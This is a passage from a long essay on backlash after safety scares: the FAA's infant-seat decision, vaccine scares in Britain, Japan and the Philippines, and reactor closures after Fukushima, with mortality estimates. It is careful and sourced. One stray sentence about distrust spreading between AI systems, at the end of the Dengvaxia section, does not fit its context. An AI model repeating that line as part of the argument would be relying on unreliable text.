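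The NTSB is right that parents with a baby in the car are safer than the average driver, and an estimate that ignored this would exaggerate the danger of driving. However, the 5.4% break-even share already accounts for their safer driving. Counting only deaths, the rule is therefore justified only if almost no families switch to driving.

### What parents would actually do

The 1995 study cost $190,000 but included no passenger survey, as an FAA official admitted when Representative Peter DeFazio pressed her. DeFazio doubted that parents would spend days on the road to save $200. David and Kathleen Tourtellotte had just told the committee that they paid that much for their 15-month-old's seat on a trip to Florida, which would have taken at least two days by car. On the flight home, an engine exploded and a panel landed on the child seat, which they believed had saved their daughter's life.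 Their choice to fly is easy to understand for a long trip, but it is weaker evidence about trips under 500 miles, where the 2011 update expects about half the switching to driving.

The flight attendants' union argued that the study could not show how many people would drive instead of flying, because it used own-price elasticity, which measures only how many stop flying when fares rise. Estimating the shift to driving requires cross-elasticity, which measures how demand for one product changes with the price of another.

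Other critics pointed out that every family meets the same extra cost when a child turns two and needs a ticket. *Allow Carriers on Planes* (Kaufman, 2026) reproduces the FAA's 1996 reply that infants normally fly free, so a compulsory seat would be a new expense for their parents. That does not answer the objection, since the ticket is also a new expense when a child turns two. Comparing how often children fly shortly before and after their second birthday would directly test how families respond. Parents may hurry to take a trip while the child still flies free, which would exaggerate the drop, but the comparison would still be more informative than an assumed one-third.

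Researchers also need to know how many infants already have their own seats. Rosenkrans (2011), in *Collective Wisdom*, reported that the FAA had collected no figures on this. The airlines' association believed that the "vast majority" of parents brought a child seat to the aircraft. Parents who already buy a ticket for the child seat would pay nothing more under the rule, so they would have no new reason to drive. In 2021, the NTSB recommended a study of how caregivers decide whether to use child seats on aircraft.

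John Goglia, a former NTSB member, suspects that the FAA's argument was a pretext for avoiding a rule the airlines disliked. In AIN's *Where is the FAA's "Diversion" Theory*, he asks why the agency did not warn people who avoided flying during the Covid-19 pandemic about the danger of driving. The airlines petitioned for a mandate in 1990, which is some evidence against his suspicion. His complaint about inconsistency is stronger, but an agency could apply an argument selectively and still be right about infant seats.

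### Ways to get infants into seats without raising fares

The FAA has relied on persuading parents. Sweedler told the hearing that persuasion had not been enough in cars, where only about 15% of children were properly restrained before states required it and up to 80% were afterward. But a parent who already owns a car seat can obey those laws for free.

If fares were lower, fewer families would switch to driving. By 2005, many airlines sold infant seats at half price. In 2008, Virgin Atlantic lent parents an infant restraint for free, though it recommended booking a discounted seat for it. A free seat would remove the reason to drive, but Gilligan said the FAA had no power to make airlines provide one.

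Airlines could instead put infants in seats that would otherwise be empty. Newman and colleagues describe an option from the FAA's 1995 report, in which a family could reserve the seat next to theirs for an infant unless the flight filled up. The physician David Bishai endorsed the idea in an editorial quoted in UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents*, and suggested that airlines also supply the child seats. US flights were 83% full on average in 2011, and infants made up about 1% of the people on board. Empty seats therefore far outnumbered infants, although the busiest flights would still have none to spare.

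Another proposal was to spread the cost over all passengers. Since about one traveler in a hundred is an infant, fares would rise by roughly 1%. That is far less than 45%, but everyone would pay it, and a few might also drive instead of flying.

Even if no families switched to driving, the rule would be an expensive way to save lives. Newman and colleagues estimated that if a seat cost $200 per round trip, the rule would cost $1.3 billion for each death prevented. To compare well with other safety measures, the total cost would have to be under $1 per child per trip, whoever paid it.

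### The present rule

The FAA came close to requiring child seats. It began work on a rule in February 1998 after a White House commission urged it to, but in January 2004 it told the NTSB that it would run an education campaign instead. The NTSB's *Disposition of Safety Recommendation A-95-51* (2004) records that the board voted that August to classify this response as unacceptable. A year later, the FAA announced its final decision not to require the seats. At the same time, the FAA (2005) made it easier for airlines to use restraints designed for aircraft, including a harness for children of 22 to 44 pounds.

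The dispute resumed after a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024. Three infants were on laps, and none had serious physical injuries, but one mother briefly thought her son had gone through the hole. The NTSB repeated its recommendation in June 2025, and an FAA spokesperson told CNN (2025) that the agency was still concerned that more families would drive.

A child under two may therefore still fly on an adult's lap. Parents may use an approved child seat if they buy a ticket for it, and many airlines let them use an empty seat. Vasile (2026) reports in *DOT to Ban Extra Fees For Family Seating on Flights* that the government is about to stop airlines from charging extra to seat young children near their parents. This would not make an infant's own seat free.

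The FAA also forbids parents to keep a baby in a wearable carrier during takeoff and landing. Kaufman praises the decision not to require infant seats, in which the FAA considered what parents would do instead, but thinks it failed to do this for carriers. The FAA based the carrier rule on crash tests of other devices, including a belt that fastened the child to the adult. It never compared those devices with holding a baby in one's arms, which is what most parents do when they cannot use a carrier.

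## Vaccine scares and the return of preventable disease

People who were afraid to fly could drive, but parents who are afraid of a vaccine usually have no substitute for it. When there is none, every refused dose leaves someone unprotected, so the diversion share is 100%. A scare therefore raises total harm whenever the vaccine is safer than going without it.

The danger of skipping a vaccine against a contagious disease depends on how many other people skip it. When nearly everyone else is vaccinated, an unvaccinated child is rarely exposed to the infection, and even a tiny risk from the vaccine could exceed the risk of refusing it. As more parents refuse, the infection spreads and refusal becomes more dangerous than vaccination. The number of people who refuse can therefore determine whether total harm rises or falls, unlike in the robotaxi example.

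Some of the people harmed had no choice about vaccination. Whooping cough killed 48 infants in England between 2001 and 2011, and 41 of them were too young for vaccination to have protected them, according to *Pertussis* (2024), a chapter of the Green Book, the British government's vaccination handbook.

### Whooping cough in Britain

In January 1974, doctors at a London children's hospital described 35 children who had developed severe neurological problems soon after receiving the whooping cough vaccine. Prabhu (2025), in *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare*, explains that the doctors had treated these children over 11 years and knew that some such cases would occur by coincidence, because almost all infants receive vaccines, including those about to fall ill for other reasons. Twelve of the 35 had shown warning signs such as convulsions before they were vaccinated. The doctors still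 concluded that the vaccine was probably to blame.

Newspapers and television spread the story. In a parliamentary debate that year, a speaker claimed that the vaccine had left 1,000 to 2,000 British children with permanent brain damage. The government's advisory committee continued to recommend the vaccine, but the government launched no major campaign to defend it. In a 1977 survey by *The Times*, 47 of 97 family doctors said they would not recommend it unless a parent asked. *Pertussis immunisation and control in England and Wales, 1957 to 2012* (Amirthalingam, Gupta and Campbell, 2013) reports that uptake in England fell from 79% in 1973 to 31% in 1978. In some areas it fell to 9%.

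An epidemic followed from 1977 to 1979, with more than 102,500 reported cases. Amirthalingam and colleagues estimate that 38 people died, about 5,000 went to hospital, 200 developed pneumonia and 83 had convulsions. The next epidemic began in 1981 and was larger, according to the CDC, the main US public health agency.

The scare did not cause all of this illness. Whooping cough peaks every three to five years even where uptake is high, and the often-quoted rise from 2,069 reported cases in 1972 to over 65,000 in 1978 runs from a quiet year to a peak. The ages and locations of those who fell ill are better evidence of the scare's effect. Children under five, the group with low uptake, caught the disease at a considerably higher rate than in earlier epidemics, and the rate was especially high in the areas where uptake was lowest. We would expect this pattern if the scare caused much of the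 epidemic.

The scare's effect on deaths is less clear. England and Wales recorded 13 deaths from whooping cough in 1974, when the scare had only just begun, and 38 over the three years of the epidemic, which is about the same annual rate. The true numbers were higher both before and during the scare, because doctors do not recognize every case in infants. The 38 deaths are therefore the recorded total for the epidemic, and it is unknown how many deaths the scare added.

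#### Was the vaccine dangerous?

The National Childhood Encephalopathy Study, the first large study to test the claim, examined about 1,000 children admitted to hospital with neurological disease. In 1981, it gave a preliminary estimate of one case of lasting damage for every 310,000 doses. The estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 5.3 million.

Even if that risk had been real, refusing the vaccine would have been a bad trade for the country as a whole. Suppose that 600,000 children were born each year, roughly the number in England and Wales at the time, and that each needed three doses. A fall in uptake of 48 percentage points would then mean

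600,000 × 0.48 × 3 = 864,000 fewer doses a year

Over the three years of the epidemic, skipping those doses would have prevented about eight cases of lasting damage, or 48 at the pessimistic end of the range. But whooping cough can also damage the brain. *Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control* (Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues, 1998) puts the share of patients with severe neurological aftereffects at 0.1% to 4%. Even the lowest figure implies about 100 such cases among the 102,500 people reported ill, though some of those people would have caught the disease without the scare.

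Later research cast doubt on even the small risk estimated in 1981. Prabhu describes a reanalysis of the same data and several large controlled studies that found no evidence that the vaccine caused permanent neurological illness. Some children who seemed to have been brain-damaged by the vaccine may have had Dravet syndrome, a rare genetic disorder whose first sign can be a seizure triggered by fever after a vaccination.

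Parents in 1975 had none of this evidence. Elizabeth Miller, an epidemiologist who worked on the British studies, recalls in *Controversies and challenges of vaccination* that showing the vaccine worked was relatively easy. A few dozen case reports had started the scare, but finding out whether a rare illness followed vaccination by chance took several years.

Uptake did not pass 75% again until 1988, and it reached 92% in 1992, almost two decades after the scare began. Some parents returned to the vaccine because of the disease. By December 1977, when doctors were reporting 1,200 new cases a week, so many parents wanted the vaccine that newspapers warned of a shortage. A 1982 study confirming that the vaccine prevented serious illness also helped, as did a publicity campaign and payments to family doctors who met vaccination targets.

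### The same vaccine in other countries

Fear of the whooping cough vaccine spread well beyond Britain. Gangarosa and colleagues compared four countries that kept vaccinating with eight where opposition had disrupted vaccination. Whooping cough was 10 to 100 times less common in the countries that kept vaccinating. Three of the other countries had large, well-dated falls in uptake:

| Country | Uptake before | Uptake after | Whooping cough afterward |
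|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 90% (1974) | 12% (1979) | More than 10,000 cases a year in the years after 1983 |
| Japan | Nearly 80% (1974) | 10% (1976) | More than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths in 1979 |
| Ireland | More than 60% (early 1970s) | 30% (after 1976) | Epidemics in 1985 and 1989 |

The tenfold to hundredfold difference is better evidence that the vaccine worked than that scares caused disease. Countries diagnosed and counted cases differently, as the paper acknowledges, and uptake was sometimes low for reasons other than scares. In West Germany, only about 11% of children born in 1976, and the same share of those born in 1983, had received the vaccine. Many doctors there regarded whooping cough as a normal childhood illness. In Italy, 87% of mothers said they would follow their pediatrician's advice, but in some regions only 20% of pediatricians recommended the vaccine.

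Sweden and Japan provide stronger evidence because vaccine uptake collapsed within a few years and disease followed. But doctors in Sweden had lost some confidence in the vaccine because some vaccinated children were catching whooping cough. If the vaccine was less effective, some of the later cases would have occurred whatever parents had decided.

Americans became alarmed too, especially after a 1982 television program called *Vaccine Roulette*, but uptake did not collapse. Most children needed the vaccine to start school, and 90% to 95% had it by then. The greater danger was that manufacturers would stop making it. Facing lawsuits, two of the three US producers had stopped by 1984, and health officials warned of shortages. A federal compensation program created in 1986 reduced the manufacturers' legal risk. Without the program, American parents who still wanted the vaccine for their children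 might not have been able to get it.

The scares also led to a vaccine that caused fewer fevers and other unpleasant reactions. In 1981, Japan began switching to an acellular vaccine, made from a few purified parts of the bacterium instead of the whole killed organism, and cases fell sharply. Gangarosa and colleagues credit opponents of the old vaccine with showing the need for a safer one and encouraging better monitoring of side effects. But the new vaccine's protection wears off sooner, which probably contributed to later increases in whooping cough among older age groups, according to the Green Book. The backlash in the robotaxi example led to a repair that made every later trip safer, whereas this change reduced side effects but also weakened protection.

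### Measles, mumps and rubella after 1998

In February 1998, the British gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children. It linked the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism, but the vaccine does not cause autism. Wakefield had chosen the children selectively, and lawyers for parents suing vaccine manufacturers had paid for some of the research, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, which calls the study fraudulent, cites Danish research on 657,461 children that found no link between the vaccine and autism, even among children at high risk of autism.

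Uptake fell much less than it had for whooping cough. *Largest group of children affected by measles outbreak in Wales* (Wise, 2013) reports uptake of 92% in early 1995 and 79.9% in 2002–03. The first figure predates the 1998 paper by three years, so some of the decline may have had other causes. But measles spreads so easily that even a fall of 12 percentage points matters. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that 95% of children receive two doses.

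Measles was slow to return. There were only 56 cases in 1998, according to *European immunisation week focussing on MMR* (2016), a post by the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). A 1994 campaign had vaccinated over 8 million schoolchildren, and for several years the virus could not establish itself again. According to UKHSA's *Measles* (2026), it began to circulate continuously in 2006, once enough unvaccinated children had accumulated.

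One of the largest measles outbreaks came 15 years after Wakefield's paper, around Swansea in Wales. By April 18, 2013, there had been 808 cases, and 77 people had gone to hospital. The largest group of patients was aged 10 to 18. By then, vaccine uptake among two-year-olds in England had reached its highest level ever, but this did not protect teenagers whose parents had refused or postponed the vaccine a decade earlier.

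The harm from a vaccine scare can continue long after public confidence has returned, because a child who misses a vaccine stays unprotected until they are vaccinated or catch the disease. By contrast, someone who avoids flying for three months faces the extra danger of driving only during those months. Britain needed catch-up campaigns in 2004, 2008 and 2013 to reach many of the children who had missed the vaccine, and by 2014 the virus had again stopped circulating continuously there.

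Recent measles outbreaks are much weaker evidence of Wakefield's influence. *Measles resurgence in England* (Hani, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,821 confirmed cases between October 2023 and September 2024. Nearly 59% of the patients were under 10, so they were born long after the scare. It attributes the recent fall in uptake to difficulty getting appointments and other barriers to access, disruption during the Covid-19 pandemic, and vaccine hesitancy. People in their twenties, many of whom were due for the vaccine when the scare was at its height, made up only 10% of cases. Some of them may have missed the vaccine because of Wakefield's paper, but the outbreak as a whole had other causes.

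### Japan's suspension of the HPV vaccine

Japan's case involves a much longer delay, because human papillomavirus (HPV) usually takes years to cause cancer. In April 2013, Japan added HPV vaccines, which help prevent cervical cancer, to its national vaccination program for girls aged 12 to 16. Two months later, after alarming media reports of adverse events, the health ministry stopped actively recommending them. *Japan's Ongoing Crisis on HPV Vaccination* calls the reports unfounded.

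Girls could still get the vaccine for free, yet uptake fell from over 70% among those eligible before the national program began to less than 1% among those who became eligible afterward. This reversion was partly chosen and partly imposed. The ministry left the decision to families, but when it stopped recommending the vaccine, many parents presumably took that as a warning.

The cancer figures are predictions. *Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan's current policy* (Simms et al., 2020) used a detailed model of infection, screening and treatment to compare the collapse in vaccine uptake between 2013 and 2019 with a scenario in which uptake had stayed at around 70%. The model predicted 24,600 to 27,300 additional cervical cancer cases and 5,000 to 5,700 additional deaths over the lifetimes of women born between 1994 and 2007. A simpler model in the later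 paper gave slightly higher figures for women born from 2000 onward.

Nearly 3,000 women die of cervical cancer in Japan each year, so the predicted deaths equal a little less than two years of the present toll, spread over several decades. The number could be lower if more women attend screening or get vaccinated late. Screening could improve, since a smaller share of women attend in Japan than in most other wealthy countries.

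Researchers have observed some of the earlier steps toward cancer. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension* reports a rise in infection with HPV types 16 and 18, both high-risk, among women who reached vaccination age during the suspension. More of these women also had abnormal smear tests at ages 20 and 21. Many such abnormalities never become cancer, but the rise is consistent with the models and came well before most of the predicted cancers could appear.

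The ministry resumed its recommendation in 2022, almost nine years after suspending it. This could protect new groups of girls fairly quickly, but it does less for those who missed vaccination during the suspension. The vaccine works best before exposure to the virus, and a woman vaccinated in her twenties may already be infected. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension* concludes that catch-up vaccination probably cannot prevent all the cancers and deaths resulting from the suspension. Resuming the recommendation also did not by itself restore the trust lost in those years, and the paper reports that the public and health officials in Japan had much less confidence in HPV vaccines than people in other countries.

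### Dengvaxia and the spread of distrust

In the Philippines, the scare began with a real hazard. In April 2016, the government started giving Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine made by Sanofi Pasteur, to schoolchildren in the regions with the most dengue. In November 2017, Sanofi announced that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had not been infected before vaccination. By the time the government suspended the program, more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose.

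The warning about Dengvaxia applied to a minority of the vaccinated children. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* cites an estimate that 80% to 85% of the children in the program had already had dengue. On that estimate, the vaccine increased the risk for about 125,000 to 166,000 children and gave partial protection to at least 660,000. Going without the vaccine was safer for children who had never had dengue, but it meant losing a benefit for most of the others. An average harm rate for all vaccinated children would hide this difference.

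The vaccine gave only partial protection, so some children who had benefited from it would still catch dengue. When vaccinated children fell ill with dengue or died of it, the public and the media widely blamed the vaccine. Doctors could not tell from a single patient whether the vaccine had caused the case or failed to prevent it, because the two could look the same.

People then lost confidence in other vaccines too, although Sanofi's finding gave parents no reason to doubt the measles or polio vaccine. The Philippines had been among the ten countries with the most confidence in vaccines in 2015, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* recounts that Larson and colleagues (2019) compared survey results from that year with answers given after the scare, and found a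 significant drop in the belief that vaccines in general were important, safe and effective.

Vaccination rates fell, and the country had outbreaks of measles and polio. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of Filipino parents and other caregivers, attributes the outbreaks to the loss of confidence. The timing fits, but the scare was probably not the only cause. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery* describes a shortage of health workers and the difficulty of delivering vaccines across more than 7,000 islands. Those problems would have kept some children unvaccinated even without the scare. Confidence also plummeted between 2015 and 2018 in Indonesia, which had not used Dengvaxia on a large scale.

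*Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit* reports that one speaker went further and said that distrust of Dengvaxia had reduced uptake of Covid-19 vaccines in the Philippines, Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam. This is weaker evidence than the survey by Larson and colleagues, because Covid-19 vaccines were themselves controversial and a summary of a talk cannot show how many refusals were due to Dengvaxia.

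Vaccine confidence in the Philippines had begun to recover by 2020 but was still below its 2015 level. Filipino policymakers interviewed about the scare described the recovery as "endless."

The warning led directly to the end of the dengue program. Stopping it protected some children and deprived others of the vaccine's benefit. The warning also reduced trust in other vaccines, which could have caused more harm than the dengue vaccine did. The formula used earlier omits this harm because it counts only abandoned use of the product that caused the alarm. A full calculation would add the harm from parents refusing other vaccines as a result. Researchers have also looked at whether distrust spreads from one AI system to others.

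### Whether openness about a harm protects trust

The usual argument for disclosing side effects, even after cases like these, is that people will believe health officials who call a vaccine safe only if those officials also speak up when something is wrong. A brief pause in the use of one Covid-19 vaccine in the United States gives this argument some support.

On April 13, 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot in the brain, as *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* recounts. Vaccinations resumed later that month. Unlike the autism claim, this danger was real, but it was very rare.

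*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* reports on two large online surveys of US adults about the pause. Two-thirds had heard of it, and 44% of those could name blood clots as the reason without prompting. The effect on unvaccinated people was mixed and depended on how much they trusted the health authorities. Vaccine hesitancy in this group had been rising before the pause, kept rising during it and leveled off afterward. The researchers concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination.

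The trend is hard to interpret because the unvaccinated population was changing. Willing people were getting their shots throughout that spring, which would raise the hesitant share of those who remained even if nobody changed their mind. The leveling off is therefore somewhat reassuring, but the surveys cannot show how many people would have been vaccinated without the pause.

They also found that distrust had spread to some extent, as it had in the Philippines. People whom the pause had made less willing to get vaccinated were less inclined to take any Covid-19 vaccine, including those the agencies had not paused. Americans worried about clots could have chosen another vaccine, and the pause would then have done almost no harm, but those who rejected all of them went without protection during a pandemic.

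Dengvaxia is the strongest evidence against the claim that openness protects trust. Sanofi disclosed a real danger, and confidence collapsed anyway. But differences in the circumstances could explain the contrast. Hundreds of thousands of children had already received the vaccine, and their parents had no way to undo it. A child might catch dengue years after the injection, so the danger could last. Politicians turned the scare into a partisan fight, and some news coverage was false. The late discovery of the problem and the fight over it may have done more damage than the disclosure.

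Sanofi would not necessarily have protected trust by withholding its finding, either. If someone else had discovered it, Filipino parents would have had another reason to distrust vaccines. Meanwhile, more children who had never had dengue would have received the vaccine. Their parents needed to know about the risk, regardless of how disclosure affected confidence.

The length of a suspension may matter more than the decision to suspend. US agencies stopped all use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but the pause ended within the month. Japan's health ministry took the milder step of no longer recommending HPV vaccines, which remained free, but that suspension lasted almost nine years. Nearly all the girls who became eligible in its early years went unvaccinated.

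## Nuclear power after Fukushima: what replaced the closed reactors

An accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in March 2011 led Japan and Germany to shut nuclear reactors. Japanese parents could still choose the HPV vaccine, but the shutdowns affected everyone on the grid, whether they feared nuclear power or not. Economists have since estimated that the shutdowns caused deaths in both countries. In Germany, the deaths came from air pollution, mostly because coal plants ran more. In Japan, they came in cold weather, after electricity became more expensive and people used less of it.

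### The accident and the evacuation

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off northeastern Japan caused a tsunami that left more than 18,000 people dead or missing. The tsunami also flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and disabled its cooling systems, causing the cores of three reactors to melt. The next day, the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometers of the plant to leave. In April, it extended the order to people who would otherwise receive an extra radiation dose of at least 20 millisieverts a year (*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?*). That is roughly eight times the average dose from natural sources. More than 150,000 people had to move.

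The Japanese authorities have attributed one death to radiation, that of a worker with lung cancer. The UN's scientific committee on radiation found no documented harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation, and it considered future effects such as cancer unlikely to be discernible, according to the UN Information Service (2021). Residents could still die from radiation exposure, since a small number of extra cancers would be too small to detect among the many ordinary ones. In *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, written for a Japanese anti-nuclear group, Kataoka rejects the committee's finding as "unilateral."

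The evacuation killed far more people. Buses rushed patients out of hospitals without the care they needed, and more than 50 died during the journey or soon after, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*. *Public health after a nuclear disaster* cites a study that followed 1,215 elderly residents of care facilities until 2013. Those evacuated had 3.37 times the risk of death of those who stayed (confidence interval 1.66 to 6.81).

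Counts of indirect deaths in Fukushima Prefecture range from more than 1,700 to about 2,200, depending on the date. Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) gives a larger number, 3,810 by the end of 2025, but that number covers the earthquake and tsunami as well as the nuclear accident. All these totals are approximate. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* explains that "disaster-related death" is a legal category. Local committees decide each case when a family applies for compensation, without uniform standards and sometimes without a medical evaluation.

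Residents' doses were low partly because they left, so the low doses don't show that the accident itself was nearly harmless. A fair comparison of nuclear power with coal should count evacuation deaths against nuclear power, because another serious accident would probably lead to another evacuation. Better planning could prevent some of these deaths, for instance by letting frail patients shelter where they are until proper transport arrives.

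### Two countries shut their reactors

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. Each one stayed off after it stopped for routine inspection, and the country had no nuclear power for nearly two years from September 2013. Coal and gas replaced most of the lost output.

Germany faced no comparable earthquake or tsunami risk, but its government's response was more permanent. The country's 17 reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity. Chancellor Angela Merkel had recently extended their operating lives, but her government reversed that decision after Fukushima. Eight reactors closed for good under a law that took effect in August 2011, and the last three shut in April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

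Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) notes that no cost-benefit assessment supported the decision. Even so, 81% of Germans still favored the phase-out years later. They may well have included people living downwind of a coal plant, few of whom would have known that the policy made their air worse.

### The German estimate

The economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated how the closures affected public health. Their journal article appeared in 2022, but the figures below come from their January 2020 working paper, which covers the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017.

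The economists collected hourly data on the output and costs of individual power plants from 2010 to 2017, along with electricity demand, prices and weather. They used machine learning to estimate how much each plant would have produced, hour by hour, if the ten reactors had stayed open. The difference between this estimate and actual output is the effect of the closures. Simply comparing pollution before and after the closures would have been misleading, because wind and solar power were growing and fuel prices were changing.

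The closures removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. The main replacements were coal power and imports. Fossil-fuel plants produced 15% more than they otherwise would have, and imports were 37% higher. The economists estimated that this caused 1,100 additional deaths a year in Germany, based on the extra pollution from each plant, the number of people living nearby, and published research on how harmful such pollution is.

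| Yearly effect of the closures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 1,100 × $7.9 million | $8.7 billion |
| Carbon dioxide | 36 million tons × $50 | $1.8 billion |
| More expensive electricity | | $1.6 billion |
| Total cost | | $12.1 billion |
| Benefit from less accident risk and waste | 53 million MWh × $3 | $0.16 billion |

World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* (2020) reports that most electricity producers made higher profits because prices rose. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned coal plants, so they lost little from the substitution. Consumers paid the higher prices, and the pollution harmed people who breathed it.

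### How much the assumptions matter

Pollution deaths account for more than 70% of the total cost, so the result depends heavily on how deadly the pollution is and the value placed on a life. If the pollution were half as deadly as assumed, the closures would have caused 550 deaths a year and cost about $7.8 billion. With no pollution deaths, they would still have cost $3.4 billion, about 20 times the estimated benefit.

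The accident risk is harder to estimate, because serious accidents are rare and their costs depend on things like how long people must stay away. The figure of $3 per megawatt-hour could easily be several times too low. But for the benefit to match the total cost, it would have to be

$12.1 billion / 53 million MWh ≈ $228 per MWh

or 76 times higher. Suppose that an accident would cost $500 billion. The ten reactors would then need to have one about every 40 years to justify closing them on these figures. The world's fleet of more than 400 reactors has had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima, 25 years apart.

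The same comparison can be made for deaths alone. If a German accident killed 2,200 people through a badly run evacuation, the ten reactors would have to cause such an accident every two years to match 1,100 pollution deaths a year. A much deadlier accident is possible, and some people will legitimately prefer a steady number of deaths to that risk, but their preference doesn't make the closures safer on average.

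Death counts also leave out much of the harm an accident does, such as the loss of a home town, which is hard to value in money. Fifteen years after the disaster, evacuation orders remained in seven municipalities, and 26,281 people, including those displaced by the earthquake and tsunami, were still evacuees, according to Jiji Press' *26,000 People Still Evacuated 15 Years after Tohoku Triple Disaster* (2026).

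Radioactive waste is a weaker reason for early closure than it appears. Closing a reactor stops it from producing more spent fuel, but the country must still store the fuel already used.

### What would have happened anyway

Germany had planned to give up nuclear power long before Fukushima. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government agreed with the operators on a gradual phase-out in June 2001, according to Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026). Under that plan, some of the ten reactors would have closed during the 2010s even without the accident in Japan.

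By March 2011, though, Merkel's extension had replaced the plan, so keeping the reactors open is a reasonable baseline for judging her government's decision to close them. It is less reliable for judging what Fukushima caused, because a later government might have cancelled the extension. Only some of the estimated 1,100 deaths a year from closing the reactors are due to the accident, and how many is uncertain.

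An alternative history that starts earlier is even harder to test. *A comparison between the German energy policy the last 20 years* (2024) asks what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors from 2002 and possibly built more. That requires guesses about two decades of construction costs and politics, whereas Jarvis and his colleagues needed only to predict how existing plants would have run. In *Critical response to the scientific article "What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?"*, Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues dispute the conclusion that Germany would have been better off.

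#### Renewables

Renewable power grew by more than enough to replace the lost nuclear output, so fossil-fuel generation fell overall, as defenders of the phase-out point out. But without the closures, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal and gas instead. Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* reports that, according to the working paper, Germany would have burned a third less coal and a quarter less gas for electricity if it had kept its reactors while still building renewables.

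This reply holds only if Germany would have built as many renewables with the reactors still open. If the phase-out made politicians and investors more willing to pay for wind and solar power, keeping the reactors would have led to fewer renewables, and the estimate of 1,100 deaths is too high. But Germany had been subsidizing renewables heavily for a decade before Fukushima, so much of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

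Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a different criticism. He told Grist that everyone already knew coal was probably more harmful than nuclear power, and that the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. Jarvis replied that the debate about the phase-out had mostly concerned prices and carbon emissions, and that the paper added an estimate of the harm from air pollution. Delucchi's question matters more for deciding whether to build new reactors than for deciding whether to close working ones while coal plants are still running.

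#### Trade and the changing fallback

Importing electricity moved some of the harm to other countries. The additional imports came especially from Denmark, France and the Czech Republic. French electricity is mostly nuclear, while Czech plants burn a lot of coal. The economists counted deaths only in Germany, so their estimate leaves out any deaths caused by extra generation elsewhere.

By the time the last reactors closed, the power source replacing them had also changed. During the energy crisis of 2022–2023, Germany kept its final three reactors running for three and a half months longer than planned. *Postponing Germany's nuclear phase-out* estimates that this reduced gas-fired generation in Europe by 2.9 terawatt-hours, including 1.6 in Germany. Air pollution from gas causes far fewer deaths than air pollution from coal, so losing a terawatt-hour of nuclear power probably did less harm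 in 2023 than in 2012.

Coal closures should reduce the harm further. A government commission proposed ending coal power by 2038. *Effects of a Coal Phase-Out on Market Dynamics* (2019) models its proposals as cutting lignite capacity by 10.9 gigawatts and hard-coal capacity by 14.9 gigawatts from 2017 levels by 2030. Once the coal plants are gone, the reactor closures can no longer cause deaths by making them run more. But Germany was due to shut its remaining 11.4 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in the same period, and keeping it would have allowed coal plants to close sooner.

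It is therefore risky to multiply 1,100 deaths by the number of years since 2011. Two attempts at a total differ by a factor of four. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* puts avoidable deaths at 5,800, while the campaign group WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) puts them at 24,000 by March 2026. Dividing each estimate by the extra carbon emissions that go with it shows where they disagree:

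| Estimate | Extra carbon emissions (million tons) | Extra deaths | Deaths per million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, per year | 36 | 1,100 | 31 |
| *Atomausstieg*, total | 230 | 5,800 | 25 |
| WePlanet, total | 950 | 24,000 | 25 |

The estimates use similar figures for deaths per unit of extra fossil fuel but differ on how much extra fuel Germany burned. WePlanet assumes that coal replaced almost all the lost nuclear output, which is hard to reconcile with the large role of imports in the working paper and of gas in 2023. Its estimate also covers a longer period than the others, but that alone cannot explain a fourfold gap. WePlanet's total is probably much too high.

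### Cold weather in Japan

The best-known estimate for Japan concerns people who used less electricity. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examines what happened when utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels and raised their prices to cover the cost. Prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions and much less in others, because regions had depended on nuclear power to different degrees.

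The economists used these differences to estimate how far people cut their electricity use when prices rose. They then found that cold weather had become deadlier as prices increased. Very cold days kill people, particularly the old and the sick, and a household that turns the heating down to save money loses some of its protection from the cold.

In a 2019 version of the paper, they estimated that higher prices had caused at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, where 28% of Japan's population lived. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total would be

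1,280 / 0.28 ≈ 4,600 deaths

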